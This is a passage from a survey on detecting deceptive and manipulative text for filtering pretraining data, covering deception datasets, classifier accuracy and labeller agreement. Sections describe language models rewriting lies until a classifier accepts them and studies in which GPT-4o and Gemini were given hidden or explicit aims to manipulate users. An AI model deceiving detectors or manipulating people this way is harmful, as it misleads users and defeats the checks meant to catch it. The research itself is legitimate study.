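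To check whether the standard cues went with deception, the team first measured more than 50 features of each text, including its length, pronouns, emotional words and sensory detail. They then calculated each feature's correlation with the deception label, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. No correlation in the three collections exceeded 0.09 in either direction, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

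Repeating the analysis on four older English collections produced some significant correlations, but they were still weak. The strongest was in DecOp, a collection of 2,500 short essays in which people argued for or against their own views on topics such as abortion and euthanasia. Honest writers used "I" more often, with a correlation of 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in the labels. The useful cues also differed between collections. A score meant to measure how authentic a text sounds correlated with honesty in the opinion essays, but very weakly with deception in single-sentence statements.

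The team also tested classifiers on topics that were not in the training data. The table shows the accuracy of the best model that used only the measured features, a fine-tuned language model given the text itself, and GPT-4o-mini, which had only a short prompt defining deception. The last column shows GPT-4o-mini's recall on the deceptive texts.

| Collection | Best feature-based model | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini's recall |
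|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, German, first version | 58% | 57% | 51% | 26% |
| DeFaBel, German, second version | 53% | 55% | 55% | 15% |
| DeFaBel, English | 53% | 53% | 47% | 9% |
| DecOp (opinion essays) | 74% | 78% | 51% | 3% |
| CrossCultDe (opinion essays) | 66% | 62% | 51% | 2% |
| Intention (plans for the coming week) | 63% | 70% | 55% | 0% |
| OpenDomain (single-sentence statements) | 58% | 72% | 63% | 27% |

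On the second German version and the English version, no model did much better than chance. The fine-tuned model scored 57% on the first German version, but only by labeling every text deceptive. The same kinds of model did fairly well on the older collections.

GPT-4o-mini had the opposite bias and labeled most texts truthful. On Intention, it labeled every text truthful. The three other language models that the team prompted the same way, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, had a similar bias. When prompted to reason step by step, the smaller models instead labeled too many texts deceptive and were not much more accurate. Two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did not do substantially better and labeled most texts truthful whatever the prompt.

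The models' explanations suggest why. Mistral-7B, which the team examined most closely, tended to label a text honest if it was plausible, coherent or sincere in tone. Some participants had argued that camels store fat in their humps and others that they store water there, and each group included people who believed their claim and people who did not. In the examples that Velutharambath and colleagues print, Mistral labelled the texts from all four kinds of author as honest. It credited one text with correcting the misconception that the humps store water and another with correcting the misconception that they store fat.

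These models are old, and today's best would know that a camel's hump stores fat, but that knowledge would not reveal which of two people arguing for this answer believed it. A stronger model could help only if the two people's texts differed in some way that depends on belief, and the correlations give little reason to expect that here.

Lies may still leave traces that these experiments missed. The participants had little to lose, and the English test set had only 150 texts, so a weak signal could have gone unnoticed. The task was also very hard, because everyone was trying to persuade and a liar can use the same techniques of argument as an honest advocate. In the DecOp essays, by contrast, people who gave their real opinions may simply have written more personally. DeFaBel is probably the better guide for a filter, because product pages, campaign speeches and sales messages are all attempts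 to persuade, whether or not their authors are honest.

### What the older classifiers learned

Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) had already given reasons to doubt the high scores. In *UNIDECOR*, they combined 14 English datasets that included reviews, court testimony, opinion essays and games, then fine-tuned a language model on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Most models did worse on the other datasets than on the one they were trained on, and transfer worked best between similar datasets.

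Even some of those results were unimpressive. A model trained on one set of reviews scored an F1 of 0.66 at finding the fakes in OpSpam, a set of hotel reviews. Half of the OpSpam reviews were fake, so flagging every review would have scored 0.67. On Diplomacy, a negotiation game in which about 5% of the messages were lies, one measure of accuracy reached 95% while the F1 score was 0, because the models found no lies.

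The cues did not transfer well between datasets either. Velutharambath and Klinger expected liars to avoid "I", but the word was associated with deception in eight of the 14 datasets.

The way researchers built the datasets helps explain this. For OpSpam, they copied honest reviews from sites such as TripAdvisor and paid online workers to write the fake ones. Guests who choose to review a hotel differ from people who write reviews for money in many ways besides honesty, so a classifier could separate the two groups without learning anything about lying. For another dataset, DeRev, researchers used a list of linguistic cues to decide which Amazon book reviews were fake. A classifier trained on those labels might only learn the list, and the researchers later released a new version to fix the problem.

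Something similar may affect Hippocorpus, a collection of about 5,000 personal stories that several recent studies use. The honest writers described something that had happened to them in the past six months. The others received a short summary of someone else's event and made up a story to fit it. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these stories, and the ten word stems that most influenced its predictions included "ago", "year", "recent", "month ago" and "last". Those words might reflect real memory or, equally, the instruction to pick a recent event.

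One way to remove such differences is to have the same person write about the same event twice. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to write a true account of something in their own lives and a version with lies that would gain them an advantage, such as getting a job or avoiding a fine. The dishonest versions were typically about two-thirds true. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B distinguished them from the honest versions with 64% accuracy.

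That is better than chance, so lying probably leaves some trace in personal stories. But the trace is weak, and most deceptive web pages are not personal stories.

### Rewriting a lie so that it passes

In January 2025, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether a language model could hide signs of deception in text. They asked GPT-4-turbo to rewrite 262 made-up stories from Hippocorpus so that they would seem truthful to people. The rewriting had only a limited effect on the classifiers. A fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 78% to 71%, or to 77% when the prompt also asked for details that nobody could check. A simpler model based only on words and short phrases stayed at about 64%.

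The rewriting worked much better when it had a specific target. When the team gave GPT-4o the simpler classifier's ten most important word stems and its current score for each story, the classifier's accuracy fell to 51%. When they told GPT-4o that human readers would take detail as a sign of honesty, those readers' accuracy also fell to chance. The stories fooled only the target they were written for, whether that was the classifier or human readers.

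Pfründer and colleagues published a harsher test in October 2026. They tested a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a relative of the classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* filter, with 78% accuracy on Hippocorpus. They picked stories it classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. They then gave Llama 3.3 up to ten attempts to rewrite each story and showed it the classifier's label after every attempt. Llama got 90.6% of the lies past the classifier, compared with 52.7% for human volunteers.

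Someone writing a scam page has no reason to attack a pretraining filter this way and won't see its scores. A more relevant result is that when Llama paraphrased each story once for comparison, with no mention of deception, the classifier accepted 35.4% of the lies as true. Part of this may be a statistical effect of starting with only the most confident verdicts. Still, Pfründer and colleagues warn that any retelling, translation or summary might hide a lie in the same way.

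Even when Llama was prompted to make true stories look deceptive to the classifier, it succeeded only 4.2% of the time, while people succeeded 52.2% of the time. This classifier seems to label text from a language model as honest whatever its content. If other classifiers behave similarly, a filter would tend to keep fraud polished with a chatbot and remove clumsier writing by people.

### Where detection does work

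Some kinds of deception are much easier to detect because there is evidence beyond the author's style. False claims about the world are the simplest case. In OpenDomain, people wrote single-sentence truths and lies on any subject. GPT-4o-mini detected only 27% of the lies, but 93% of the statements it labelled as lies were lies. It can identify a false statement about geography without any information about the author. Current models have far more factual knowledge, so they are most likely to have improved at detecting this kind of deception, and a model that can search for evidence should do even better.

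This kind of checking has the same limits as the falsity rule. It misses palters, which are true statements used to mislead, and it can't determine whether a seller's claim is true when the claim is "only 3 left" or that there is a rival offer on a house.

Fake reviews have been the most popular subject in the field, accounting for about 42% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed. Classifiers can do well on them within one dataset, and Loconte and Kleinberg mention a system that identified deceptive opinions with 89.8% accuracy. Tracing the people who commissioned the reviews is more convincing. One UNIDECOR dataset contains about 118,000 online reviews, and its creators found the fakes by following tasks on crowdsourcing sites that offered money for writing them. A developer could use the same kind of evidence to remove known fake reviewers from a corpus, but this requires information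 about authors and accounts, which a classifier that reads only the review doesn't have.

Phishing is probably the easiest kind of deception to detect, because a filter doesn't have to judge sincerity from style. Thieves send the same message to thousands of people with small changes, so a filter can use one known copy to detect the others. If a message claims to come from a bank, a mail provider can also compare the sender's address with the bank's and check where any links lead.

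A pretraining corpus usually preserves less of this evidence. Text extraction may discard the links, and deduplication removes many of the repeated copies that would show a message was a template. A developer looking for phishing could search for templates and check web addresses before those steps. These checks would catch the phishing email but might also flag the thriller that reprints it.

### What a deception filter would select

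A general deception filter's results would depend heavily on the source of its training labels. A classifier trained on the DecOp essays would learn to associate a lack of "I" with dishonesty, even though encyclopedia articles, instruction manuals and most news reports also avoid "I". With Hippocorpus, it might learn to score stories higher if they mention how long ago something happened. With OpSpam, it would learn what reviews by paid online workers look like, which might at least help remove other paid reviews.

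Clarke's proposal avoids these datasets by having an existing language model score the text. The DeFaBel results suggest that the scores would depend largely on whether the text was plausible. When Mistral wrongly labeled an honest author's text as deceptive, the reason it gave most often was that the author had misrepresented facts or science. A filter trained on such scores would in practice apply the falsity rule, even if the scoring model was prompted, as in the DeFaBel experiments, to put intention before accuracy.

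A better labelling model would make fewer factual mistakes, but if an honest seller and a bluffing one both write that another buyer has offered more for the house, it would still give their messages the same score.

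## Labelling manipulation and training a classifier to find it

Manipulation may be easier to detect from text alone than deception. A guilt trip, for example, has to mention something to feel guilty about, whatever its author believes. Several research teams have asked people to label conversations as manipulative or harmless, then tested classifiers against those labels. The classifiers' scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much the labellers agreed.

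### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is how often two labellers give the same answer, but this can be high by luck. If two people each call 70% of dialogues manipulative at random, they will agree on 58% of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, while Fleiss' kappa handles larger panels by comparing every pair of labels that a dialogue receives.

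Suppose three people label ten dialogues. All three choose "manipulative" for five dialogues and "harmless" for two. They split two to one on the other three, with a majority for "manipulative" in two cases and for "harmless" in one. Every pair of labellers agrees on the seven unanimous dialogues, and one of the three pairs agrees on each split dialogue, so the observed agreement is (7 + 3 × 1/3) / 10, or 0.80. Of the 30 labels, 20 are "manipulative", so two labels drawn at random would match with a probability of (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55.

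Under a common rule of thumb, repeated in *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, one above 0.60 is "substantial", and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

Kappa can be very low when one label is rare. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes two rounds of labelling in which the labellers agreed on 97.2% of Instagram messages but had a kappa of 0.112. In the final set, 41 of the 7,528 messages were harassment. Kappa can also be low when nearly everything gets the label. For *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers checked 24 chatbot outputs for undesirable habits. Their kappa was 0.630 for policing the user's tone but 0.111 for sycophancy, which they marked in almost every output. They also disagreed about how much agreeableness was too much.

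Manipulation is probably rare in a pretraining corpus, so a developer would need to measure more than raw agreement. If two labellers each flag 10 pages out of 1,000 and only five of those pages are the same, they agree on 99% of the pages. But their kappa is 0.49, and they disagree about 10 of the 15 pages that either flagged.

### The labelled conversations

The best-known collection, *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), comes from film scripts. The researchers started with 220,579 exchanges from 617 films, too many to label by hand. They searched for likely candidates using 175 phrases common in manipulative talk and a classifier trained on dialogues that had been flagged by GPT-4 Turbo and then checked by hand. Seventeen college students labelled the candidates, three to a dialogue. The final collection has 4,000 dialogues, of which 70% are manipulative by majority vote. Agreement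 between the labellers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.596.

The definition covered any use of language to change or control how someone thinks or feels for the manipulator's benefit, even without trickery or pressure.

All the dialogues in MentalManip are fiction, and a screenwriter wrote each guilt trip for one character to use on another. The narrowed technique rule removes only text that manipulates its own reader or teaches the reader to manipulate someone, so a labeller following it would keep nearly all of them. A classifier can learn to recognise guilt trips from this dataset, but the positive labels are wrong for that rule.

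*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of the reality show *Survivor* to get conversations closer to real life. The resulting dataset, MultiManip, has 220 dialogues, about half of them manipulative. Five students labelled each dialogue, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.429. They found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to label but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. *Survivor* contestants compete for a prize and expect each other to scheme, so some of these dialogues resemble the house seller's bluff as much as they resemble emotional abuse.

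For *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a larger collection, ReaMent, from automatic transcripts of unscripted web videos. They sampled 102,000 dialogues, used a language model and the MentalManip phrases to pick out those likely to contain manipulation, and added some that neither had flagged. They labelled 9,401 dialogues and kept 5,000 after discarding those with low-quality labels.

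| Collection | Source | Dialogues | Labellers per dialogue | Manipulative | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip (2024) | Film scripts | 4,000 | 3 | 70% | 0.596 |
| MultiManip (2025) | Reality television | 220 | 5 | About half | 0.429 |
| ReaMent (2025) | Web videos | 5,000 | 3 | 68% | 0.52 |

The ReaMent kappa is a little more worrying than it looks, because labellers first had to match the existing labels on at least 85 of 100 MentalManip dialogues. Those who passed had shown that they saw manipulation much as the earlier students did, but they still reached only moderate agreement. They were usually confident in their answers, so they probably weren't just guessing when they disagreed.

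Unlike a web corpus, these collections consist of short conversations in which one person tries to influence another, not the reader. They contain no product pages, phishing emails or guides to controlling a partner. Other researchers have labelled propaganda and persuasion techniques in news articles and memes, but a developer who wanted a general filter for web pages would have to collect most of the labels from scratch.

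### Which questions labellers agree on

"Is this manipulative?" combines several questions, and people find some of them much easier than others. In *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked them separately. A language model wrote scenes in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and people edited the scenes for realism. Five people labelled each of the 1,021 texts: a teenager aged 18 or 19, a parent, a psychologist, a teacher and a communications expert.

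The labellers agreed most on whether the target gave in, with a kappa of 0.914, although this figure excludes their frequent "hard to assess" answers. The next four figures are weighted kappas, which treat near misses as less serious than large disagreements. Agreement was 0.680 on how strongly the target resisted, 0.414 on how clearly any influence was present, 0.303 on how openly the influencer showed their intention, and 0.143 on how serious the consequences of giving in would be.

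In one text, a mother tells her son Kuba that nobody will take him seriously if he goes to school in ripped jeans. A teenager and a communications expert both thought the influence was clearly visible and the intention open. The teenager listed an appeal to fear and called the likely consequences significant. The expert did not list an appeal to fear, called the consequences moderate, and noted that Kuba also used a technique when he said that everyone wears such jeans.

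These results count most against the effect rule. Under that rule, labellers must decide whether a page would harm its readers, which is close to the question on which Szczęsny and colleagues found the least agreement. The intent rule does only slightly better. The labellers agreed most about events that the text describes, which suggests that a labelling guide should ask for visible features wherever it can. But even for visible techniques, two labellers' lists for the same text overlapped by only about 36% on average.

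People can agree much better about deception when they have evidence of what the author was thinking. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled 600 scenarios in which a language model might deceive someone. Each output included the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, whereas a web page doesn't include a record of its author's reasoning. The experts' kappas for the answers were above 0.85 in economics, entertainment and healthcare, but only 0.55 in education.

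### What the classifiers got wrong

Wang and colleagues found that language models often flagged harmless dialogues in MentalManip as manipulative. Of the 899 dialogues that all three labellers had called harmless, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 (35%), Llama-2-13B flagged 879 and Llama-2-7B flagged 895. The Llama models were therefore hardly distinguishing between dialogues. Wang and colleagues noticed that swearing and other general toxicity tended to trigger these false positives.

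This kind of mistake would make a manipulation filter work much like an ordinary toxicity filter. It would remove a blunt argument between friends and might keep a polite guilt trip.

Wang and colleagues then tried to improve the models. Giving GPT-4 Turbo three labelled examples in its prompt raised its accuracy from 66% to 72%, mainly because it caught more of the manipulative dialogues. Fine-tuning on seven existing datasets about toxicity and mental health didn't help. With most of these datasets, Llama-2-13B still flagged nearly every dialogue as manipulative, while a smaller model trained on comments from Fox News flagged none. Fine-tuning on MentalManip itself worked best, with an accuracy of 77%.

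Gao and colleagues did more to teach small models about harmless dialogues. They suspected that these are hard to learn from because a dialogue is harmless only when nothing in it is manipulative, so it offers few clues like the suspicious phrase in a guilt trip. They therefore had a larger model write mistaken explanations of the labels and then criticise those explanations, and trained the small models on the criticism. They also made extra training dialogues by recombining pairs that had the same label.

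The table shows each model's release year and its scores on the dialogues where all three labellers agreed. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and counts. Each team drew its own test set, so small differences mean little when comparing the GPT-4 Turbo and Llama rows with the others.

| Model | MentalManip: recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | ReaMent: recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
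|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every dialogue | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 68% | 40% | 66% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo with examples (2023) | 79% | 43% | 72% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 99% | 82% | 74% | 94% | 84% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Chat (2025) | 96% | 80% | 73% | 95% | 85% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 92% | 64% | 75% | 71% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned (2023) | 84% | 38% | 77% | – | – | – |
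| MiniCPM3-4B, fine-tuned (2024) | 90% | 47% | 79% | 90% | 43% | 80% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, fine-tuned (2024) | 86% | 44% | 77% | 83% | 23% | 81% |

GPT-5 Chat classified 71% of ReaMent dialogues correctly, but a program that flagged every dialogue (first row) would have been correct on 70%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than that program. The models from 2025 also had higher false positive rates on MentalManip than GPT-4 Turbo, although different prompts might explain some of the gap.

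Small fine-tuned models did better, especially on ReaMent, where Phi-3.5-Mini wrongly flagged 46 of 199 harmless dialogues, compared with about 168 for GPT-5 Chat. In one example, two people arrange a visit and one of them says "stupid cow". A version of Phi trained with a standard method called the dialogue manipulative because of its abrupt changes of subject and emotional language. The version trained by Gao and colleagues treated it as banter and correctly labelled it non-manipulative.

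A filter would have lower false positive rates on ordinary web pages than in these tests. Many of the harmless dialogues were collected because a model or a list of phrases had flagged them as suspicious, and a recipe would be much easier to recognise as harmless. Precision would probably be worse, however, because so little of the web is manipulative. While gathering candidates, Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had flagged in the full film collection and judged only 464 (34%) to be manipulative. The same model had a precision of 79% in their later test, where most of the dialogues were manipulative.

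Whether models flag too much or too little also depends on the type of conversation. Gao and colleagues ran the same models on LegalCon, a collection of 1,038 courtroom exchanges. GPT-5 Chat flagged most of the harmless chat in web videos but caught only 46% of the manipulation in court, possibly because lawyers tend to be polite. A filter that used one threshold for every type of page could easily remove too much informal writing and too little formal writing.

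Models are even worse at naming the technique. Khanna and colleagues tried a two-stage prompt in which the model first lists what each person says and does, then infers their intentions. On MultiManip, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 27% to 42%. Precision also rose, but recall fell from 31% to 20%. The published F1 score of 0.37 can't be right because it is higher than both precision and recall, which is a reason for caution about the improvement.

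The newest scores on these collections seem to be those for GPT-5 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5. Much stronger models have come out since and would very likely make fewer crude mistakes about swearing, so a developer should test them before assuming the table still applies.

### Whether the flagged text changes anyone's mind

All these scores measure how closely a model's labels match a labeller's. Two experiments from 2026 instead compared signs of manipulation with outcomes for the people exposed to them.

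*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called PUPPET, in which 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, such as making a lonely person depend on it. In others its hidden aim was good for the user, or it had no hidden aim. Participants rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of five to ten turns.

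GPT-4o then scored the conversations using prompts from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Scores from the MentalManip prompt had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the belief change. The correlation was 0.04 for a detector designed for courtrooms and 0.01 for one designed to detect lies by AI systems. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation, and at 0.14 it was still very weak.

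Models did much better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the participant's final rating directly. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.46 for GPT-4o and between 0.38 and 0.44 for three other models from 2024 and 2025. Even GPT-4o's predictions explained only about a fifth of the variation. The models also had each participant's starting rating, which probably helped, because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to move down than up. These correlations aren't quite comparable with the detection ones, which used only the size of the change and not its direction.

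PUPPET undermines the idea that a developer could use a manipulation detector to apply the effect rule, but it doesn't show that the detectors don't work. Even a perfect detector of manipulation might not predict belief change, because honest advice can change someone's mind and a clumsy guilt trip can fail. Shen and colleagues make a similar point.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a larger set of experiments for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to push them towards one side. In one condition, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read one-sided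 cards instead.

For the policy conversations, another language model checked each reply for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency or scarcity, and maligning an outside group. A labeller applying the technique rule might use a similar list. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

On policy, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs more than the cards did. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions, although one gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other. Results on the other topics were mixed. Explicit instructions to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing views about the investments and more people to reverse their preferences about the supplements, but didn't significantly change how many people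 committed money to their choice.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model maligned a group or made them doubt their surroundings. The analysis can't show that the cues caused these differences. For instance, the model may have used appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the associations could be due to chance.

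How much this matters depends on what the filter is for. Akbulut and colleagues consider a manipulative attempt harmful in itself because it tries to get around the other person's judgment. A developer who agrees, or who just wants a model to see fewer appeals to guilt, can use a list of cues without proving that the cues sway people. But a developer who wants to remove the most effective manipulation has no good reason to think such a list would find it.

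### Disagreement that a better model cannot remove

More care would fix the labelling errors that come from fatigue or carelessness. But *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that on subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, disagreement often reflects different reasonable readings of the text. In one MentalManip dialogue, taken from an *X-Men* film, a mutant leader tells Logan that survival requires sacrifice and that "We are the future... not them." The official label is "manipulative". Someone else could call it an ordinary political speech that plays on fear, and no further facts about the scene would settle who is right.

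The best evidence of how much this matters comes from *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue* (2026), in which Chen, Liang and colleagues turned MentalManip dialogues into audio with artificial voices. Eight student volunteers then relabelled 100 of the dialogues, both as text and as audio. All three original labellers had agreed on each of these dialogues, so they should have been the easy ones.

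The new labels for the text matched the old ones in 72% of cases. The original panel had unanimously called 50 dialogues manipulative, and a majority of the new panel agreed on only 31 of them. The new panel also called nine of the 50 harmless dialogues manipulative. With audio, agreement fell to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though the artificial voices may have changed how some lines came across.

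Chen, Liang and colleagues report kappas of 0.513 for text and 0.514 for audio. These figures overstate how well the labellers agreed overall, because they cover only the four who agreed best in each format. The broad definition may partly explain the disagreement. The most common technique the team found in the unanimous dialogues was "persuasion or seduction", with about a quarter of the technique labels, and people can easily disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation.

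A classifier that perfectly predicted the new panel's decisions on the text would have a recall of 62% and a false positive rate of 18% when measured against the original labels. A developer would think it mediocre, even though it had learned the new panel's view completely. These figures come from only a hundred dialogues and could be off by several points, but a larger sample wouldn't remove the problem.

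This is why a stronger model can't fix the labels. It can learn one panel's standard very closely, or apply a written rule more consistently than a tired student would, but it can't make two panels agree on what counts as manipulation. The fine-tuned models that scored 77 to 79% on MentalManip already matched the original labels about as well as a new group of people did, and probably better. Some further gains might come from learning those particular students' habits. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same issue for emotion labels by using the amount of disagreement to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach.

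Using language models as labellers doesn't avoid the problem, because their labels differ too. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), three models judged how often various chatbots behaved in undesirable ways. GPT-5.4 put the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 at 41.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro put it at 29.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 28.5%. The judges mostly agreed on how the chatbots ranked, so the rates probably differed partly because some judges were stricter than others. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports that switching labelling models changed three to five times as many labels as quadrupling the amount of conversation the model could see.

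A developer can handle differences in labellers' strictness by moving the filter's threshold, but disagreements about what counts as manipulation are harder because they require a decision about the definition. The developer could reduce these disagreements by labelling one technique at a time, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and by measuring agreement separately for each technique. If labellers agree about false deadlines but not about flattery, the developer could drop flattery from the list, knowing that the filter would not catch it.

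Testing a classifier only on pages where all annotators agree overstates its accuracy, because a filter also has to decide on pages where they would disagree. Wang and colleagues had to leave out 1,085 of their 4,000 dialogues to get a unanimous set. GPT-4 Turbo, when given examples, was 72% accurate on that set and 67% accurate on the full collection.

Disagreement about labels also limits how small an error rate anyone can measure. A test of whether a filter wrongly flags only 1% of harmless pages is of little use unless people dispute far fewer than 1% of the "harmless" labels. In the speech project they disputed 18%, though those dialogues came from a pool chosen to look suspicious. In a random sample of web pages, most of the harmless ones would be uncontroversial, and people would mostly dispute pages like the shop's "only 3 left" and the campaign speech.

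## Separating manipulation from fiction, advertising, politics, negotiation, history and psychology

A labelling guide can settle some of these disputes in advance by listing kinds of writing to keep. Novels, advertisements, speeches, negotiations, history books and psychology textbooks can all contain guilt trips, false deadlines or appeals to fear, and few developers would want to remove all such writing. The narrowed technique rule, which covers only text that manipulates its own reader or teaches manipulation, already protects some of it. The rest needs explicit exemptions, which help only if a classifier can learn to apply them.

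### Fiction and satire

A thriller may contain a phishing email that would work on a real customer. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1975 that a novelist isn't lying, because she only pretends to assert things, under a convention that readers understand. Someone who really asserts a thing commits herself to its truth. Searle added that a text is fiction because of what its author is doing with it, not because of any feature of its wording or meaning.

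A classifier can detect fiction without a definition of it, because novels usually contain dialogue, narration and characters with thoughts of their own. A phishing email in a novel is surrounded by these features. A workable exemption would keep any passage in which one character manipulates another. Labellers would only have to check whether the email's recipient is a character, without guessing what the author intended.

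This exemption has two gaps. A novel can manipulate its readers through its characters, for instance by making every member of a minority a thief. Many frauds also take the form of a story, such as a stranger's message that her late husband, a government minister, left 12 million dollars in a frozen account, or a seller's tale of an invented customer who lost 20 kilos on his pills. A classifier that learned to treat stories as harmless would keep both frauds in the corpus.

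Satirical news is harder to separate from deceptive text than novels are, because it copies the form of what it mocks. *WISE* (2025), which compares satire with false news, notes that satirical articles often read like legitimate reporting, with only absurd events or a sarcastic tone to show that the writer is joking. An early system by Victoria Rubin and colleagues used hand-built linguistic cues to detect satire and reached an F-score of about 0.87. *WISE* leaves open whether newer classifiers can reliably detect irony.

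A filter can exempt satire by keeping false stories that the writer expects readers to recognise as false. Some readers will still believe them, and a labeller who does will mark the article as deceptive. This mistake is more likely if text extraction removes the site's name. A developer could avoid much of the problem by checking page addresses against a list of well-known satirical sites before extraction, which is probably more reliable than training a small classifier to recognise satire.

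Classifiers can also mislabel true stories because of their style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reviews evidence that fake-news detectors often rely on an article's style rather than its accuracy. In one experiment, rewriting false news in the style of reputable outlets lowered detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%. In another, detectors labelled real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. Pfründer and colleagues found the reverse with personal stories, where paraphrasing made lies pass as honest, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the classifier and its training data. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* considers style a plausible but not yet sufficient explanation for false alarms on legitimate celebrity news.

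### Advertising

Advertisers often use flattery, urgency and scarcity to change what readers do, so a filter that looks for listed techniques could easily flag most advertising. Filters could borrow an exemption from consumer law called puffery, which means praise so exaggerated or vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. The exemption covers a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world, but not a claim that its coffee cures diabetes.

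A labeller can apply this distinction fairly easily, and it would stop a rule against exaggeration from flagging many product pages. It wouldn't exempt the shop page, because "only 3 left" is a specific claim that buyers rely on. The legality of such claims depends on whether they are true. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, for example, bans sellers from falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time. A labeller, unlike a regulator, can't ask the seller for records to check the claim.

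The best detection result for commercial text comes from a slightly different problem, detecting pages that sellers write to persuade AI search tools to rank their products first. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores how strongly each page uses persuasive devices. It caught 89.6% of attacks written as reasoned arguments and 96.2% of those written as reviews, while flagging only 1.2% of honest texts. A conventional safety classifier caught almost none of the attacks because their text contained nothing harmful.

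This is a very good result, but the system measures hard selling rather than dishonesty. The honest texts scored near zero because they rarely used any device forcefully, and a single forceful device was enough to push a text's score to 0.8 or more. An honest shop that forcefully advertised its closing-down sale would probably score high too. A developer could probably use the system to remove hard selling, whether true or false, but to remove only dishonest advertising they would still need to know whether the claims were true.

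The system was weakest on attacks that promoted an informational page instead of a product. The attacks it missed averaged 0.17 for comparative claims, compared with 0.69 for all attacks. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) similarly found, across six languages, that subtle persuasion from language models consistently lowered detectors' performance, though openly persuasive text from the models could be easier to detect than human persuasion. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could distinguish fake product reviews from real ones.

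A filter that removes open advertising is therefore likely to miss disguised advertising. A classifier could easily learn to recognize a "sponsored" notice, but publishers who print one are honest about the payment, while the deceptive version of the same article leaves the notice out.

### Political writing

Researchers have studied political manipulation for longer than most other kinds, usually under the name of propaganda. *Prta* (2020), which describes a tool for analysing propaganda in the news, defines it as a deliberate attempt to influence someone's opinion. By this definition, propaganda can be true or false, and it can be harmful, harmless or even good. A campaign speech is propaganda whether or not the candidate is honest, and so is a poster asking people to wear seat belts.

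Researchers usually find propaganda in text by labelling the techniques it uses. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) lists 18, all of which a reader can judge from the article alone. The list leaves out card stacking, presenting only the facts that favour one side, because a labeller would need other sources to see what was missing. Leaving it out is sensible for a labelling project, but card stacking is one of the main ways to mislead people without saying anything false.

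Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (*Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, 2023) looked for 23 persuasion techniques in 1,612 news articles in six European languages and marked more than 37,000 passages, about 23 per article. A filter that removed every article containing even one of these techniques would probably remove most political journalism. SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, used this kind of labelling in 2023 and also asked teams to sort articles into reporting, opinion and satire.

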